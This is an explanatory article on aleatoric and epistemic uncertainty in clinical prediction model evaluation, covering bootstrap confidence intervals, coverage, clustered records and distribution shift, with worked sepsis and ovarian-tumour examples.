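# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in clinical model evaluation: why confidence intervals cannot show how a model will perform in unseen populations

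## What a clinical model's evaluation measures and what it leaves uncertain

A clinical prediction model is an equation or algorithm that uses predictors, such as a patient's age, blood results or scan features, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will have an outcome such as death within six months. Researchers usually summarise a model's performance as a single figure with a confidence interval, both computed on one fixed set of patients, the test set. The interval reflects how much the figure would vary across test sets drawn from the same population. It does not account for the possibility that hospitals adopting the model treat quite different kinds of patients.

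Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself and remains even with the best possible model for the given predictors. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and the right further data could reduce it. Much of the difficulty for a hospital considering a model is working out which data those are.

### From one patient's risk to a performance figure

CRASH is a web tool for patients admitted to hospital with traumatic brain injury. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) show its output for a hypothetical 54-year-old, who is given a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability within six months. This estimate describes a group, meaning that 59 of 100 people with the same recorded characteristics would be expected to die or become severely disabled. Whether developers use logistic regression or machine learning,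 they produce a rule that turns predictor values into a probability.

A model tends to perform better on the patients used to develop it than on other patients, because it also fits chance patterns in that sample. The 2024 *Tutorial* on clinical prediction research for venous thromboembolism (blood clots in the veins) gives this bias, called optimism, as the reason for testing on other data. The simplest remedy is to fit the model on some of the patients (the training set) and score it on the rest (the test set). *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins et al., 2024) advises against splitting the data this way because it leaves fewer patients to build the model from, and favors methods that reuse the whole sample many times.

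Both approaches are forms of internal validation, in which the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place or period. This is a harder test, but those patients also come from a particular population. The source population is the one the test patients come from, and the target population is the patients on whom a hospital will use the model.

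*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compares 32 performance measures on one example, ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The external test set contains 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

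Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model places at or above a chosen risk threshold. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10% with ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. At that threshold, the model flagged 414 of the 434 cancers, a sensitivity of 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model places below the threshold. Of the 460 women with benign tumours, 296 fell below it, a specificity of 64%.

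AUROC, also known as the c-statistic, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. The ADNEX test set has 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, and the model ranked about 91% of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.91. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The ADNEX risks of all 894 women add up to about 353 expected cancers, but there were 434, or 23% more. The predicted risks were therefore too low on average, even though the model ranked these women well. Good ranking does not ensure good calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold.

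The measures also respond differently when the population changes. Sensitivity depends only on patients with the outcome, and specificity only on patients without it. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) derives from this that sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC stay the same if only the ratio of the two groups changes. The share of flagged patients who have the disease does change with that ratio. It was 72% (414 of 578) in the ADNEX test set, where nearly half the tumours were malignant. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be about 23% at a clinic where one tumour in ten is malignant.

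### Chance, ignorance and the single patient

Suppose that 0.59 is exactly the right probability for people with the CRASH patient's recorded characteristics. Nobody can say whether this patient will be among the 59 in 100 who have the outcome or the 41 who do not. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. A yes-or-no outcome with known probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.24 here, and data on other patients cannot lower it. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) add in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that a prediction is not wrong just because two patients with identical predictor values have different outcomes.

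The CRASH risk estimate of 0.59 may also be wrong, because it depends on a limited number of patients, the hospitals available to the developers, and one form of equation chosen among many. This uncertainty about the estimate is epistemic. The tool prints a 95% interval of 0.477 to 0.693 beside the risk, but the interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from the limited number of patients.

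Aleatoric uncertainty, the part attributed to chance, is irreducible only for a given set of predictors. A coin toss normally counts as pure chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification methods, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. In medicine, for example, a new scan measurement may separate brain-injury patients who had looked identical.

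An older name for this dependence on predictors is the reference class problem. The logician John Venn wrote in 1866 that any individual has an indefinite number of attributes and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Each class can have its own frequency of the outcome, and nothing about the patient identifies one class as the true one. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) illustrates this with six patients, three of whom will have an event. There are nine ways to split them into a high-risk group of three with two events and a low-risk group of three with one. All nine splits have the same discrimination and calibration, but each patient is in the high-risk group in some splits and the low-risk group in others.

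Stern reports that Lemeshow and colleagues compared two intensive care mortality models, Apache II and MPM II, on 11,320 patients. The models had similar discrimination and calibration, and their predictions differed by only 0.01 on average. For 19.8% of the patients, however, their predicted probabilities of death differed by more than 20 percentage points. The models shared only three risk factors, so much of this disagreement may reflect different reference classes rather than an error in either model.

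### Estimation, model and applicability uncertainty

Barreñada and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty in clinical prediction into three parts according to where the ignorance comes from.

Estimation uncertainty arises because the training sample is finite. If two teams draw samples of the same size from one population and fit the same kind of model, they will get somewhat different equations. The differences shrink as the samples grow, and standard statistical intervals can quantify this uncertainty.

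Model uncertainty means not knowing which model specification is best. Developers have to choose a method, such as regression, random forests or neural networks, and decide which predictors to consider and how to tune the model. Different defensible choices give the same patient different risk estimates, and a published study normally reports the results of only one set of choices.

Applicability uncertainty concerns the use of the model in a particular setting. Part of it comes from data. Hospitals define and measure the same variable differently, and a missing test result can mean something different where doctors order the test routinely than where they order it only when they suspect a problem. The rest comes from populations, which differ in their mix of patients, how common the outcome is, how patients are treated, and how strongly the predictors are associated with the outcome. The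 population within one hospital also changes over time.

The distinction matters because each kind of uncertainty has a different remedy. Adding more patients of the same kind reduces estimation uncertainty efficiently, but in an experiment with 59,400 ovarian cancer models, Barreñada and colleagues found that it did little to reduce the rest. Standard measurement protocols and studies across several hospitals address applicability uncertainty, but someone has to organise them deliberately. A single-centre study gives hardly any indication of how large that uncertainty is.

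Papers differ in what they mean by "epistemic" uncertainty. Riley and colleagues use the term for the instability that sampling variability causes during model development, which is roughly what Barreñada and colleagues call estimation uncertainty. A paper that reports "epistemic uncertainty" in this narrower sense may have left out model choice and applicability entirely.

### The patient and the population

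The interval of 0.477 to 0.693 around one patient's CRASH risk is for a prediction about people with one particular set of characteristics, while the 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.93 around ADNEX's AUROC is for a summary of the model's behaviour over a whole population of women with ovarian tumours.

A model's performance across a population can be measured precisely while its risk estimates for individual patients remain uncertain. Barreñada and colleagues note that two models can be equally useful for a population and still disagree about a given patient, often so much that one model's risk estimate favours treatment and the other's does not. They consider this disagreement acceptable when deciding whether to adopt a model, but a reason for caution in the consultation.

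An interval for a group of patients with the same score is easy to mistake for an interval for an individual patient. Riley and colleagues describe a model that estimates the risk of breast cancer recurring within five years. In its evaluation data, the interval for the actual risk among women with an estimated risk of 0.8 ran from 0.78 to 1.00. This range describes uncertainty about the group's risk, and the women in the group may differ in age, tumour type and everything else that went into the score.

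Because outcomes are partly random given the predictors, even the best possible use of ADNEX's predictors would probably give an AUROC below 1. This limit comes from the disease and the available measurements. The AUROC of a particular model in a particular population is still a fixed number, and researchers are unsure of it only because they tested 894 women rather than the entire population.

### Which data would reduce the ignorance?

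Sampling error is the difference between a figure computed on a finite test set and its value in the whole source population. It is epistemic by the usual definition, because more test patients reduce it. People often call it aleatoric because chance determines which patients are sampled, and reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about unfamiliar patients. The two problems are different, but "aleatoric" is the wrong label for sampling error.

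Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, correct the same habit among physicists, using the error bar on an estimated rate of random events as their example. The error bar expresses ignorance of the rate, so it shrinks with more observations even though each event remains just as random. They call this ignorance "statistical" epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty from a change of domain between training and use is also epistemic, but they class it as "systematic" because more data from the original domain does not remove it.

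The useful distinction for clinical evaluation is therefore between epistemic uncertainty that more patients from the same source would reduce and epistemic uncertainty that they would not. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the second kind exists by constructing a very small example. A clinical version follows.

In a simple example, patients belong to either group 0 or group 1, and everyone in the dataset belongs to group 0. An unknown value *J* is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. Outcomes in group 0 are fair coin flips whatever *J* is, while every outcome in group 1 equals *J*. Without knowing *J*, a prediction for a group 1 patient has one bit of uncertainty (log 2, or 0.69, in natural units). None of this uncertainty is due to chance, because someone who knew *J* would predict perfectly. Observing one group 1 outcome would remove the uncertainty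 by revealing *J*, but even a million more group 0 patients would not reduce it, because their outcomes don't depend on *J*.

Young also works out a noisier version in which outcomes in group 1 match *J* only nine times in ten. This introduces some chance, and the epistemic part falls to 0.368 natural units. It stays at that value no matter how many patients from group 0 are observed. After *k* patients from group 1, it is at most 0.6 to the power *k*, so after ten it is at most about 0.006.

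A dataset may contain a few members of the missing group. Young shows that the ignorance then declines as the sample grows, but that a sample of *n* patients reduces it very little unless the group's share is at least about 1/*n*. If a group makes up one patient in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including nobody from it.

Young calls the two kinds of ignorance sample-reducible and mechanism-reducible, where the "mechanism" is the method of collecting the data. The proof uses a deliberately artificial construction in which group 0 carries no information about group 1. Real patient groups share much of their biology, so results in one usually give some guide to results in another. How good that guide is remains an empirical question, which the proof does not settle. The proof does rule out the general assumption that enough data from the original source will eventually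 resolve everything except chance.

### The dispute over the two terms

Some researchers would go further and drop the pair of terms. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that the division, as machine-learning researchers commonly use it, is incoherent because two words cover too many quantities. "Aleatoric" has referred to randomness in the training data, randomness in the evaluation data, and the uncertainty a model would retain after unlimited training. These can differ, since a poorly designed model may remain uncertain even where the data are perfectly regular. Researchers have also defined "epistemic" in several ways, based on density, information and variance.

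*Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a case in which definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. The evidence has left only two plausible models, and they predict opposite outcomes, each with 100% probability. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among plausible models, but close to zero if it means how many models are still plausible. A related conflict arises in Young's two-group example, where the standard formula counts the whole bit of uncertainty as epistemic, but the standard definition, uncertainty that vanishes with more training data, excludes it.

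Bickford Smith and colleagues replace the aleatoric and epistemic categories with an account that starts from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. They define uncertainty as the lowest loss a decision-maker can expect, given current beliefs. This is the variance under squared-error loss and Shannon entropy under logarithmic loss, so the choice of measure follows from the decision. The reducible part is the amount by which that expected loss would fall, on average, given unlimited further data collected under a stated policy, and the irreducible part is whatever would remain.

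They distinguish uncertainty from the dispersion of the data, which is a property of the world, and from predictive performance, which is the loss that the model's predictions incur against real outcomes. A model can be confident and perform badly, so they insist on evaluating it against something outside the model.

The criticism is correct about the formulas, and it matters most for software that reports an "epistemic" score for each prediction, because the score depends on the definition used. It matters less for the ordinary meanings of the words. Bickford Smith and colleagues define reducibility relative to a policy for collecting data, and Young defines it relative to a class of data sources. Both papers make reducibility depend on which further data could be collected, and clinical evaluation needs that idea. The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are still useful if writers state which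 further data they mean.

### How populations differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the source and target populations in their patients, the measurements, or the relationship between predictors and outcomes. Patients are out-of-distribution if the source population contains few or no patients like them.

A shift in case mix changes who the patients are. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) tested a model trained at Duke on patients at Emory, who tended to be younger. Only 27 of the 103 Emory cases were malignant, compared with 36 of 78 in the Duke test data. Such differences are normal. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (2026) compared three intensive-care databases in pairs and found strong statistical differences in 18 to 29 of 48 patient characteristics, depending on the pair.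 Significance tests on large databases also detect small differences, so these counts are better evidence that shift is common than that it does harm.

In a pure case-mix shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, the distribution of predictors changes but the risk for any given set of predictor values stays the same. A model that had captured those risks correctly would still estimate each patient's risk correctly. Its AUROC could still change, because very similar patients are harder to rank by risk than varied ones.

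The way patients are measured can change even when the patients themselves are similar. A hospital may switch to another manufacturer's blood test kit, so that the same blood gives a different result and the model predicts a different risk. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) identify such differences as a neglected reason why models perform worse on new data. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) also include differences in scanners and in the experience of the clinicians who read the images. They warn that calibration in particular can suffer severely.

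The relation between predictors and outcomes can also change, which machine-learning researchers call concept shift or concept drift. The STANDING Together group's *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) gives the example of an infectious disease whose deaths fell rapidly once effective vaccines arrived. A model developed before the vaccine, without vaccination as a predictor, will overstate the risk for a later patient of the same age with the same symptoms. A hospital can detect a new case mix from predictor values alone, but it needs outcome labels to detect a changed relation directly. These labels are the verified diagnoses or deaths used to check the predictions, and they take six months to arrive for a six-month outcome.

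## The case for confidence intervals from a test set

A performance figure can mislead even if a hospital's patients are exactly like those in the test set, because a small test set may by chance contain easier or harder cases than usual. Many statisticians and medical-imaging researchers consider a well-computed confidence interval the first requirement of an evaluation because it shows how large this error could be. In their view, a study that cannot precisely estimate performance for patients like those it sampled is a poor guide to performance in other patients.

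### How often studies leave the interval out

In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining a structure, such as a tumour, in an image) from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a large medical-imaging conference. They found that 54.8% of the papers gave no measure of variability and only one gave a confidence interval, yet 83.3% claimed to outperform the best existing methods.

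Christodoulou and colleagues could reconstruct the missing interval for 77 of the papers. These papers reported the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and a reference outline from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated the unreported standard deviation from the mean score, using a curve fitted to the results of an earlier competition, and checked the method on 56 other competitions. The median interval was 0.03 wide, while the median gap between the best and second-best method was 0.01. In 64.9% of the papers, the second-best method's score lay inside the best method's interval.

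Two methods can differ in performance even when one's score lies inside the other's confidence interval. Researchers usually test both on the same images, and an image that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other, so they can often measure the difference more precisely than either score. *PaReGTA* (Yoon, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared models that identify patients with chronic migraine from health records. The best model had an F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who have the condition) of 0.8147, with an interval of 0.8002 to 0.8287. A rival scored 0.8025, which is inside that interval, but the interval for the difference on the same patients ran from 0.0007 to 0.0231, which excludes zero. A claim that one model beats another therefore needs an interval for the difference. Most of the MICCAI papers gave neither that interval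 nor one for each method's score.

Papers on classification, where the model assigns an image to a category, do only slightly better. According to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025), most MICCAI 2023 papers of both types reported no uncertainty. Among those that did, 12% of the classification papers and 1% of the segmentation papers gave confidence intervals.

The omission also hinders meta-analysis, which combines studies by giving more weight to the more precise ones. This weighting is impossible if the studies don't report their precision. *Machine learning applications in vascular neuroimaging* (2025), a review of models for dementia and cognitive impairment, found that many studies gave no variances or intervals, and it recommends intervals for every performance measure. *Performance of Machine Learning Models for Prognosis Prediction* (2026), a review of models for oral cancer,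 did not pool its results, partly because variances were incomplete and the studies differed greatly.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, also recommended in draft guidance of January 2025 that manufacturers give confidence intervals with all performance estimates for AI-enabled devices. The draft recommends separate results for subgroups defined by patient characteristics, geographic site and equipment. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) calls the intervals an FDA requirement, but it cites this draft, whose recommendations are nonbinding. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that guidance on AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

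### A sepsis model tested on 500 septic patients

Suppose researchers test a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test set includes 500 patients with sepsis, and the model flags 400 of them. Its sensitivity is 400/500 = 0.80.

Each septic patient counts as 1 if the model finds them and 0 if it misses them. If the model finds each patient with probability 0.8, each result has variance 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variances of independent results add up, so the total number found among *n* patients has variance 0.16*n*. Dividing the total by *n* to get the sensitivity divides the variance by *n*², which leaves 0.16/*n*. The standard error is the square root of this, or 0.4/√*n*. For 500 patients it is 0.018, and 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.80 give a 95% interval of about 0.765 to 0.835.

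If the model had found 4,000 of 5,000 septic patients, the sensitivity would still be 0.80 but the interval would be about 0.789 to 0.811. With ten times as many patients, the interval is narrower by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Halving the width takes four times as many patients.

Small test sets give wide confidence intervals. If a model detects 40 of 50 septic patients, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 0.69 to 0.91. If two models both have a true sensitivity of 0.80 and each is tested on a different set of 50 septic patients, their measured sensitivities will differ by at least 8 percentage points more than a third of the time. When they do, a paper that reports only those two figures will make one model look clearly better.

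The *n* in the formula is the number of septic patients, and a large test set may contain few of them. If 5% of patients have sepsis, researchers need about 10,000 patients to get 500 septic ones. The subgroup results that the FDA recommends have the same problem. If one hospital contributed 50 of the 500 septic patients, the interval for that hospital would be about as wide as the one for the small study.

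### The percentile bootstrap

Sensitivity has a simple formula because it is a proportion. Other performance measures need their own formulas, and for some nobody has a convenient one. The bootstrap works for nearly all of them. It treats the test set as a stand-in for the population and draws new test sets from it. In its most common version, the percentile bootstrap, the procedure is as follows:

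1. Run the finished model once on every test patient, and store each prediction beside the patient's outcome label. The model doesn't change after this.
2. From the *n* test patients, draw *n* at random with replacement. Some patients will appear two or three times, and about 37% of them will not appear at all.
3. Compute the performance measure on this resample, using the stored predictions.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, usually at least 1,000, and keep every result.
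5. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Resampling the 500 septic patients gives almost the same interval as the formula. The number of detected patients varies between resamples with a standard deviation of about 9, or 0.018 as a proportion of 500.

Yoon and colleagues followed this procedure for their migraine models, resampling the 7,818 test patients 1,000 times. The best model had an AUROC of 0.950, with an interval of 0.944 to 0.957. They did not retrain any model or divide the data again, and they state that the interval therefore leaves out the uncertainty from those steps. It also leaves out the effect of choosing a representation and a classifier after seeing results. This matters for their comparison with the rival model, which they had trained five times from different random starting points. They used the run with the highest accuracy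 on the test set itself, which if anything makes the rival look better.

The computation typically took André and colleagues a few seconds with 9,999 resamples, the default in the Python library SciPy. With only 100 resamples, the 2.5th percentile depends on the two or three lowest results and is quite noisy.

### Coverage and width

Coverage and width describe how good a method for computing intervals is. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval. Width is the distance between the two ends of the interval, and it shows how precisely the study has estimated the true value.

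Coverage is a property of the method used to compute intervals, rather than of any single interval. The interval from 0.765 to 0.835 either contains the model's true sensitivity or it doesn't, and the 95% refers to how often intervals would contain it if researchers kept drawing test sets and computing intervals in the same way. If a method's intervals are too narrow or off-centre, they miss the true value too often (undercoverage). If they are wider than necessary, they contain it more than 95% of the time (overcoverage), which is safer but less informative. André and colleagues prioritise coverage over width because a narrow interval that misses the true value creates false confidence.

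Bootstrap intervals can fail badly in very small samples. If a model detects all 20 septic patients in a test set, every resample also has a sensitivity of 1.00. The interval then runs from 1.00 to 1.00, even though 20 patients are too few to show that the model never misses a case. The Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, gives about 0.84 to 1.00 for the same data.

### Testing the intervals themselves

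Nobody can check coverage on an ordinary test set because the true performance is unknown, so André and colleagues built artificial populations from real results. They used 12 segmentation tasks and 12 classification tasks, with 19 trained models for each group, which made 456 model-task combinations. The images included brain scans, chest X-rays, skin photographs and endoscopies.

For each combination, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's actual results and treated it as the true distribution, so they knew the model's true performance. They then drew 10,000 synthetic test sets from this distribution at each of several sizes, mostly between 10 and 250 cases, and computed an interval from each set. Coverage was the share of intervals that contained the true performance value. They repeated this for different interval methods and performance measures, which took about 250,000 hours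 of computing time.

The first of their five findings is that a reliable and precise interval needs a test set of between a few dozen and several thousand cases, and the other four findings largely explain why the range is so wide.

To get a confidence interval 0.1 wide, researchers typically need about 50 test cases for segmentation but about 250 for classification. André and colleagues suggest this is because each classified image gives only one right-or-wrong answer, while a segmentation score combines decisions on every pixel.

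The number of test cases needed also depends on the performance measure. An interval 0.05 wide typically required about 250 cases for the mean Dice score and about 1,000 for balanced accuracy (the average of the model's accuracy in each class), while 1,000 were not enough for the AUROC. Intervals for measures based on the distance between two outlines also needed many cases to reach the intended coverage. These measures have no upper limit, so a few very bad outlines can dominate the mean.

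In tasks with several classes, coverage depends on how the measure combines the classes. Micro-averaging pools all the decisions, while macro-averaging computes the measure for each class and then averages the classes equally. Plain accuracy, which is micro-averaged, reached about 94% coverage with 50 cases, and balanced accuracy, its macro-averaged counterpart, needed three times as many to reach similar coverage. A rare disease may have only a handful of cases in the test set, but macro-averaging gives it the same weight as a common one. Clinicians often want this equal weighting, so André and colleagues advise choosing the measure for clinical reasons and then planning a large enough sample for it.

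Finally, the choice of interval method matters. The percentile bootstrap was the most dependable across settings, and the "basic" bootstrap was nearly always the worst. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa), which is SciPy's default, often did best for means but failed for medians, where its coverage got worse as the test set grew. With only 10 cases, the percentile bootstrap covered the true accuracy about 91% of the time and the Wilson interval close to 95%. The Wilson interval's advantage has little practical value, because the typical classification interval at that size was about 0.5 wide. Methods that guarantee coverage under very weak assumptions gave intervals that were typically at least twice as wide as the usual ones, and often more than three times as wide.

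As a test set grows, the error in a confidence interval's coverage generally shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, while the interval's width shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*. Intervals for the AUROC typically reached 92.5% coverage with about 25 cases but were still wider than 0.05 with 1,000. An interval from a modest test set may therefore have accurate coverage but be too wide to support a decision.

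Most of the severe coverage failures in classification came from test sets in which some classes were much rarer than others. In segmentation, they often came from a few extreme scores. A small sample can easily contain too few or too many such cases, and no choice of interval method can fix that. The populations in the experiment were fitted curves rather than real patients. The findings held under three other ways of fitting the curves, so they are less likely to be an artefact of the fitting method. But the experiment did not test coverage when the population changes, because every synthetic test set came from the same curve that supplied the true value.

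### Several records from one patient

The formula and the ordinary bootstrap both assume that the observations are independent. Hospital data often violate this assumption. A sepsis model may score the same patient every few hours, and an imaging dataset may contain several scans of one person.

Suppose the 500 septic cases in the example are five records from each of 100 patients. In the extreme case, the model finds sepsis in all five of a patient's records or in none. The test set then contains only 100 independent results, so the standard error is 0.4/√100 = 0.04 and the interval is about 0.72 to 0.88. Resampling the 500 records separately would give an interval of about 0.765 to 0.835, less than half the correct width.

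A patient's records are usually similar but not identical, so the right width lies in between. If *m* is the number of records per patient and *ρ* is the correlation between two of a patient's records, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With five records and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3 and the interval becomes about 0.74 to 0.86.

The remedy is to resample patients. In the second step of the bootstrap, the researchers draw 100 patients with replacement and include all of each patient's records. Because each person's records stay together, the interval reflects how much patients differ from each other. Researchers can resample whole hospitals for the same reason.

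Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, compared six models pretrained on large collections of health records across 14 prediction tasks. They resampled individual observations rather than whole patients, reasoning that clinicians would use such models repeatedly on the same patient. They warn that their intervals may understate the uncertainty about new patients. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model needs to know how it will perform on those patients. André and colleagues left clustered data out of their experiment, so their sample sizes apply only to independent cases.

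### Adding the uncertainty of the model

The bootstrap holds the model fixed, so its interval leaves out estimation uncertainty, which comes from the limited number of development patients. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, propose that validation studies report this uncertainty too.

Let *Q* be the measured performance, *θ* the coefficients or other parameters of the model, and *d* the validation sample, meaning the patients used to test it. The law of total variance splits the variance of *Q* into two terms:

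Var(Q) = Var_θ( E_d(Q | θ) ) + E_θ( Var_d(Q | θ) )

In the first term, E_d(Q | θ) is the average performance that one particular model would show over many validation samples. This term, called the model term, measures how much that average varies between the models that development could have produced. The second term, called the validation term, is the sampling variance averaged over those models. A conventional study treats the published model as the only one possible, so the model term is zero by construction and the conventional confidence interval includes only the validation term.

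Sadatsafavi and colleagues demonstrate the method with GUSTO, a large trial in patients with heart attacks. They developed a model to predict death within 30 days on 1,231 patients from one region, 99 of whom died, and validated it on 1,717 patients from another region, 95 of whom died. To represent the models that other development samples could have produced, they drew 5,000 sets of coefficients from the distribution implied by the fitted model and its standard errors, and applied each set to the same 1,717 patients. The variance of the 5,000 results gives the model term, and the average of the 5,000 sampling variances gives the validation term.

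| Measure | Estimate | Conventional 95% interval | Interval including model uncertainty | Model's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.054 | 0.037 to 0.055 | 12% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 36% |
| Calibration slope | 1.13 | 0.91 to 1.34 | 0.67 to 1.58 | 78% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It depends heavily on which patients happen to die, so swapping one plausible model for another changes it little. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are spread correctly. It is 1 if they are, and below 1 if high risks are too high and low risks too low. The slope depends directly on the size of the coefficients, and 99 deaths are too few to estimate them very precisely. Including the model term makes the slope's interval about twice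 as wide.

The split also indicates what further research would help. More validation patients would most reduce uncertainty in the Brier score, and a larger development sample would most reduce it in the calibration slope. For net benefit, which weighs correctly treated patients against unnecessary treatment, the model's share of the uncertainty fell from 58% at a treatment threshold of 2% to 26% at 10%. Decision-makers who use different thresholds could therefore reasonably ask for different follow-up work.

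For a hospital assessing the performance of a particular model, the conventional interval is the relevant one, because the hospital will install a single equation whose coefficients won't vary. Sadatsafavi and colleagues accept that researchers must assess the model as it will be used, but they point out that developers often revise models, and that a guideline committee may regret endorsing one whose next version performs quite differently. The wider interval is better suited to judging how strong the evidence behind a model is.

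### The population behind the interval

Neither term in the formula represents an unsampled population. The model term is calculated from the development patients and the validation term from the validation patients. In this example, those patients come from two of GUSTO's 16 regions, so patients in the other 14 do not affect either term. The model term, as Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculated it, also covers only estimation uncertainty. They note that the choice of predictors, the handling of missing values and the selection of patients add more uncertainty, and they leave it to other methods to assess whether two populations are comparable.

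Other supporters of intervals also limit their claims. Christodoulou and colleagues call precision necessary but not sufficient for deciding whether an algorithm is ready for the clinic. André and colleagues define the confidence interval by how much the estimate would change across "different test sets drawn from the same population". Without added assumptions, an interval from a single test set cannot describe performance in other populations. For the sepsis model, the range of 0.789 to 0.811 describes what to expect from more septic patients like the original 5,000, at the same hospitals and under the same conditions.

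## Why no interval from one test set covers an unseen population

A hospital considering the sepsis model wants to know what share of its own septic patients the model will find. The reported sensitivity of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.835, from 500 septic patients) may not match that share, both because it contains sampling error and because the hospital's patients may differ from the source population.

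### The two parts of the error

Let θ̂ be the reported sensitivity, θ_S the model's true sensitivity in the source population, and θ_T its true sensitivity in the target population. The error of the forecast is

θ̂ − θ_T = (θ̂ − θ_S) + (θ_S − θ_T)

The term θ̂ − θ_S is the sampling error, and θ_S − θ_T is the population gap, which is the difference in true performance between the two populations. Unlike the sampling error, the population gap does not depend on the size of the test set.

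The bootstrap estimates only the spread of the sampling error. Every resample consists of patients from the source population, so the variation between resamples contains no information about θ_T. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) makes the same point about cross-validation, which also assumes that the test data and the patients the model is later used on come from the same distribution.

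With more test patients, the interval narrows around θ_S. If θ_S differs from θ_T, the interval will eventually exclude θ_T, the value the hospital needs. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025), a paper on simulated survey answers, gives a formula for how often the interval covers θ_T. If θ_S and θ_T differ by Δ and the standard error is *s*, an ordinary 95% interval covers θ_T with the probability that a standard normal variable lies between Δ/*s* − 1.96 and Δ/*s* + 1.96.

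Suppose the sepsis model's sensitivity is 3 percentage points lower at the new hospital. By this formula, an interval from 50 septic patients has about a 92% chance of covering the new hospital's value. The chance falls to 61% with 500 patients and to less than 0.1% with 5,000. Coverage is highest with 50 patients only because that interval is the widest.

### A hospital with a different mix of patients

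The gap can be much larger than 3 points. Suppose sepsis comes in two types, A and B, and the model detects A more easily. Of the 500 test patients, 400 have type A, and the model finds 360 of them (0.90). The other 100 have type B, and it finds 40 (0.40). In total, it finds 400 of the 500, which gives the reported 0.80.

At the new hospital, 30% of septic patients have type A and 70% have type B. If the model detects each type as well as before, its expected sensitivity there is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.55. This is far below the interval of 0.765 to 0.835, although the researchers computed the interval correctly and the model has not changed. The difference of 0.25 in sensitivity between the two populations is about 14 times the standard error.

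The bootstrap varies the mix of types a little. The number of type B patients in a resample of 500 has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 9. A resample that matched the new hospital would need 350 type B patients, which is 28 standard deviations above the mean and will never occur in practice.

*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) calls a characteristic like sepsis type a "prediction error modifier", meaning it is associated with the size of the model's errors. When such a characteristic is distributed differently in the target population, the model's performance in the source population can be a poor guide to its performance in the target, even if predictors relate to outcomes in the same way in both. The model can also perform better in the target population than in the source. At a hospital that saw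 only type A, it would find 90% of septic patients.

### Larger test sets and separate results by type

Testing more patients with the same mix of types would only narrow the interval around 0.80, which would still exclude 0.55. Extra patients help if they come from other kinds of places. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) describes how to estimate performance in a target population from several source studies. Its method requires every kind of patient in the target population to have some chance of appearing in at least one of the studies, which is easier to satisfy than the same requirement for a single study.

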